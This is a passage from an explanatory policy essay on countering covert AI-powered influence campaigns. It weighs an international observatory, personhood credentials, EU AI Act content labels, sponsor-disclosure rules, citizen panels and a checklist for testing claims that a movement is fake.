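DiResta blames the Stanford observatory's closure on political pressure from people who denied the result of the 2020 election. Stanford said in 2024 that it had not given in to outside pressure and that the observatory's founding grants were running out. Both accounts could be true, since political attacks can make new grants harder to get.

The observatory's critics feared that officials could get lawful posts removed by passing complaints through a university. According to DiResta, the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent the observatory's 2020 election project 15 relevant tips, none of which included a request to remove anything. The researchers thought nine were worth passing to a platform. DiResta helped run the project, but a House committee has published the documents, so readers can check her account.

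That dispute is about reporting posts that are still online. Studying accounts that a platform has already removed can't get anyone censored, so X could resume the releases without resuming the rest. The main risk is to privacy, because platforms sometimes remove real people's accounts by mistake, and a release would give those people's posts to strangers. A platform could reduce that risk by withholding names and requiring researchers to keep the data secure.

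Twitter's releases were voluntary, so a new owner could stop them. European law requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to some data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so. The US government seems interested in this kind of research again. Around the time of X's announcement, a State Department contractor advertised for people who could map bot networks and analyze foreign propaganda.

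### An international observatory

In the accepted version of their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues propose a UN-backed AI Influence Observatory. Platforms and AI companies would send it anonymized signs of coordination, and civil society groups would send reports. It would issue quick public warnings that ranked each incident by how sure it was of the source and how much civic harm it expected, and it would keep a searchable database of verified incidents. The observatory was still only a proposal in late 2026.

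An observatory could connect evidence held by different companies, such as one operator's ChatGPT requests and the resulting posts on X. But companies would have to choose to take part, and X has already left similar arrangements.

Ranking incidents by expected harm also seems unwise. Hardly anyone saw the Chinese posts about data centers, but they could have received a high rating for the harm they might do, and the OECD's database already lists them as harmful. Ratings based on measured reach would be less likely to spread alarm.

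The board's membership would be another difficulty. Schroeder and colleagues want it to include rotating delegates from member states alongside independent technologists and watchdog groups. The Stanford observatory studied networks linked to Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, and covert operations by contractors connected to the Pentagon, so some of the delegates would be judging their own governments.

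### Proof that an account belongs to one person

A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets people prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe how such a system would work:

1. A person applies to an issuer, which could be a government or a private organization. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and doesn't already have one of its credentials. Somewhere this check relies on an offline step, such as the in-person process of getting a passport.
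2. The issuer gives the person a credential to store on a phone or other device, and keeps as little information about them as possible.
3. When a website asks for proof, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic message showing that the device holds a valid credential, but not which one.
4. The credential produces a different pseudonym for each website. If its holder tries to open a second account on the same site, the site recognizes the pseudonym and can refuse. The issuer and other websites can't use it to trace the person, even if they share their records.
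5. The credential expires or requires the holder to prove their identity again from time to time, which makes it harder to sell.

Adler and colleagues favor several credential issuers, so that none has too much power. With three issuers and one account per credential, a person could open three accounts on a site. An operator with 1,000 personas would then need the help of at least 334 people. If each credential cost a hypothetical $20 to rent, the operator would pay $20,000, compared with about $72 a month for text from a small model. Bans would also be more effective, because an operator who lost 600 personas would have to recruit at least 200 more people to replace them.

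The design assumes that AI systems can't pass for people offline and can't break the best cryptography. The second assumption is less safe than it was in 2024 because AI has become much better at mathematics, so issuers would need a way to replace the cryptography in credentials they had already issued.

One objection is that credentials may not keep people anonymous. Even if the credential itself reveals nothing, websites can still track people through their browsers, and a dishonest site could trick users into uploading a government ID. People may also stay silent because they don't trust the mathematics meant to protect them. If they refuse a credential, others could dismiss their opinions as fake, which would hurt unknown speakers, who already face the most suspicion.

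Others could be left out against their will. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identification, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Making the credential an optional badge would reduce this harm but also let personas keep posting without one.

A government that runs influence operations could also issue credentials to its own personas. A platform could stop this by refusing that government's credentials, but doing so might also shut out the country's citizens.

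Schroeder and colleagues call proof of humanity "no panacea", partly because operators can hijack verified accounts. They would prioritize regulating the companies that sell fake engagement and influence campaigns.

Existing products provide only part of what Adler and colleagues describe. In October 2026, X introduced a check for accounts that its systems flag as possible bots. The user must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). This can show that a person is present, but it doesn't seem to stop the same person from passing the check for 50 accounts.

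World, the identity company that Sam Altman co-founded, tries to give each person only one ID. Its "Orb" device photographs people's faces and irises. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that the company made its ID available to Zoom's business customers in October. The system compares the Orb's picture with a new selfie and the video call, then shows a "Human" badge. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, but employers can extend this to 30 days.

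Regulators have objected to how World collects its data. Courts or agencies in Kenya and the Philippines found that offering people cryptocurrency made their consent invalid, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". Personhood credentials don't require iris scans or payments for them, since an issuer could rely on passports or tax numbers.

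None of this would help with the influencer who has a hidden sponsor. They are one real person with one account, so they could get a credential honestly and pass every check. The credential might even make the paid message more convincing.

### Labels for AI content

The European Union now requires some AI content to carry labels under Article 50 of its AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the article, but they aren't binding, so courts could interpret the article differently.

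Companies that provide AI systems have two main duties. First, they must design chatbots, social media bots and similar systems to tell people they are dealing with AI. The European Commission thinks AI agents should also disclose whom they are acting for, which would expose a covert campaign. Second, companies must add software-readable marks to AI-generated content. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to comply with the second duty, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

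Organizations and professionals who use AI must visibly label deepfakes, which can include realistic videos of people who never existed. They must also label AI-written text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless someone has properly reviewed it and a named person or organization takes editorial responsibility.

The news site Acutus would probably fail that test if the law applied to it. The guidelines describe a very similar case, in which one AI system reviews another's articles and a human editor checks them only superficially. Acutus also had no named editor. But labeling its articles would not have revealed who paid for them. In addition, a client who leaves all decisions about AI to a contractor has no duty to label anything.

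The law also has gaps that matter for fake grassroots opinion. Short texts that don't convey knowledge, opinions or facts need no label, so a persona might be able to post "Wow!" under a hundred videos without one. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are also exempt. An earlier draft of the guidelines would have required them to label content that could influence political opinion if they shared it on social platforms, according to heise's *AI Transparency*. The final guidelines exempt deepfakes that individuals make and post on social media in a personal capacity.

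This exemption protects ordinary people from fines for a joke, but an operator could claim it falsely. A spammer who regularly earns money from AI-generated avatars would not qualify, even outside the EU, if they expected Europeans to see the videos, but an anonymous spammer may be hard to find and fine.

The machine-readable marks could be more useful against covert operators because the AI company adds them whether or not the operator wants them. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice generally calls for several layers of marking. But operators can alter text to damage the marks, and in some open models they can delete the code that adds them. Adler and colleagues also point out that personas can promote an agenda just by reposting what real people have written, in which case there would be no AI content to mark.

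Another kind of label would mark accounts that may belong to a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues suggest optional "AI shields", programs that would flag or hide suspicious posts. Running them on users' own devices would keep what users read private, but like other detectors, they could flag more real people than fakes.

### Naming who paid

To trace a paid post to the money behind it, viewers need the influencer to say who paid and, if a nonprofit paid, the nonprofit to say who funds it. US law often requires neither disclosure when the post is about a policy.

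The Federal Trade Commission expects influencers to disclose payments when they endorse a product, but its rules are about commercial advertising and generally don't cover a video about the threat from Chinese AI. Election law is mainly about candidates, and even when a campaign pays influencers, the Federal Election Commission doesn't require them to tell viewers, though the campaign has to report its spending. California requires people to disclose when a political committee pays them to post about a candidate or ballot measure, but a post about chip exports usually wouldn't be about either.

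Build American AI can keep its donors secret, so viewers who saw its name on a label would know they were watching an advertisement, but not whose money paid for it.

A better rule would require people to name, in the post, any organization that pays them to post about public policy. It would also require organizations that spend large amounts on such posts to publish the names of their biggest donors. The rule would cover ControlAI's payments to creators as well as the AI industry's. Regulators would also have a reason to ask for contracts, which would have settled who paid for the Urban Legend campaigns.

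The label would require influencers to add a line of text and might reduce their audience's trust in them. Naming donors is harder to justify, because people who support unpopular causes may face harassment. In a case that Adler and colleagues cite, the US Supreme Court called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". A high disclosure threshold, such as $50,000, would protect small donors while identifying those who could pay for a whole campaign.

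Labels also work only if influencers know who is paying them. In 2024 US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, over a scheme to send nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that hired American commentators. According to the indictment, the people behind the scheme invented a wealthy backer to deceive some of the commentators, so even an honest label could have named the wrong sponsor.

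### Asking a random group

The organizer of a citizen panel invites randomly chosen people and, from those who accept, selects a group that resembles the population, so there is no need to separate real voices from fake ones. The members hear from experts and advocates, question them and talk among themselves before they vote. Unlike an ordinary survey, their vote shows what people think after they have had time to learn about a subject.

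Ireland convened a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a chair before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The assembly recommended liberalizing the law, and about two-thirds of voters then agreed to remove the constitutional ban. However, the organizers had to drop seven replacement members because a recruiter had not chosen them at random.

It would be very hard for an operator to get into such a panel. Suppose that someone secretly paid 1,000 Americans to support a cause. If the organizer chose 100 adults at random from about 267 million, the chance that any of the 1,000 would be among them is roughly

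100 × 1,000 / 267,000,000 ≈ 1 in 2,700.

Open consultations have no such protection, even if every participant is real. Adler and colleagues mention an online contest to name a Mountain Dew flavor, which the organizers took down after a pro-Hitler slogan was among the leading entries. Personhood credentials would have limited each prankster to one vote, but pranksters could still have recruited friends to vote with them.

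Panels cost a lot per person consulted. A random group of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a panel is a poor way to find out whether 48 or 52 percent of people support a rule. The organizer can also influence the result by choosing the question and the speakers. The organizer of a panel on AI should therefore disclose its funding and let opposing groups choose some of the speakers.

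AI companies have commissioned research into such methods, including "Alignment Assemblies" that collect the public's views on how AI should behave. These panels usually only give advice, which the companies can ignore.

### Checking a claim that a movement is fake

Even without these reforms, people can test an accusation by asking five questions. The claim that China created the opposition to data centers shows how the questions work.

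1. Which accounts are fake, and how does the accuser know? Other people should be able to examine the accounts or at least some of their posts. X published screenshots but no list of accounts. If the claim is that real people took money, ask for contracts, payment records or tracked links instead.
2. How many real people did the accounts reach? Leave out likes and replies from the network itself. DiResta's rule is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", and Linvill found no engagement with the accounts he identified.
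3. What share of the whole debate did they produce? If 200 accounts post three times each, they write 600 posts, which is 0.06 percent of a debate with a million posts.
4. Does an independent poll with a random sample find the same opinion? The Annenberg surveys did for data centers, which shows that the opponents exist, whatever persuaded them.
5. What does the accuser gain if people believe the claim? OpenAI and Musk both need data centers, which is a reason to check the other four answers more carefully, but not to reject them.
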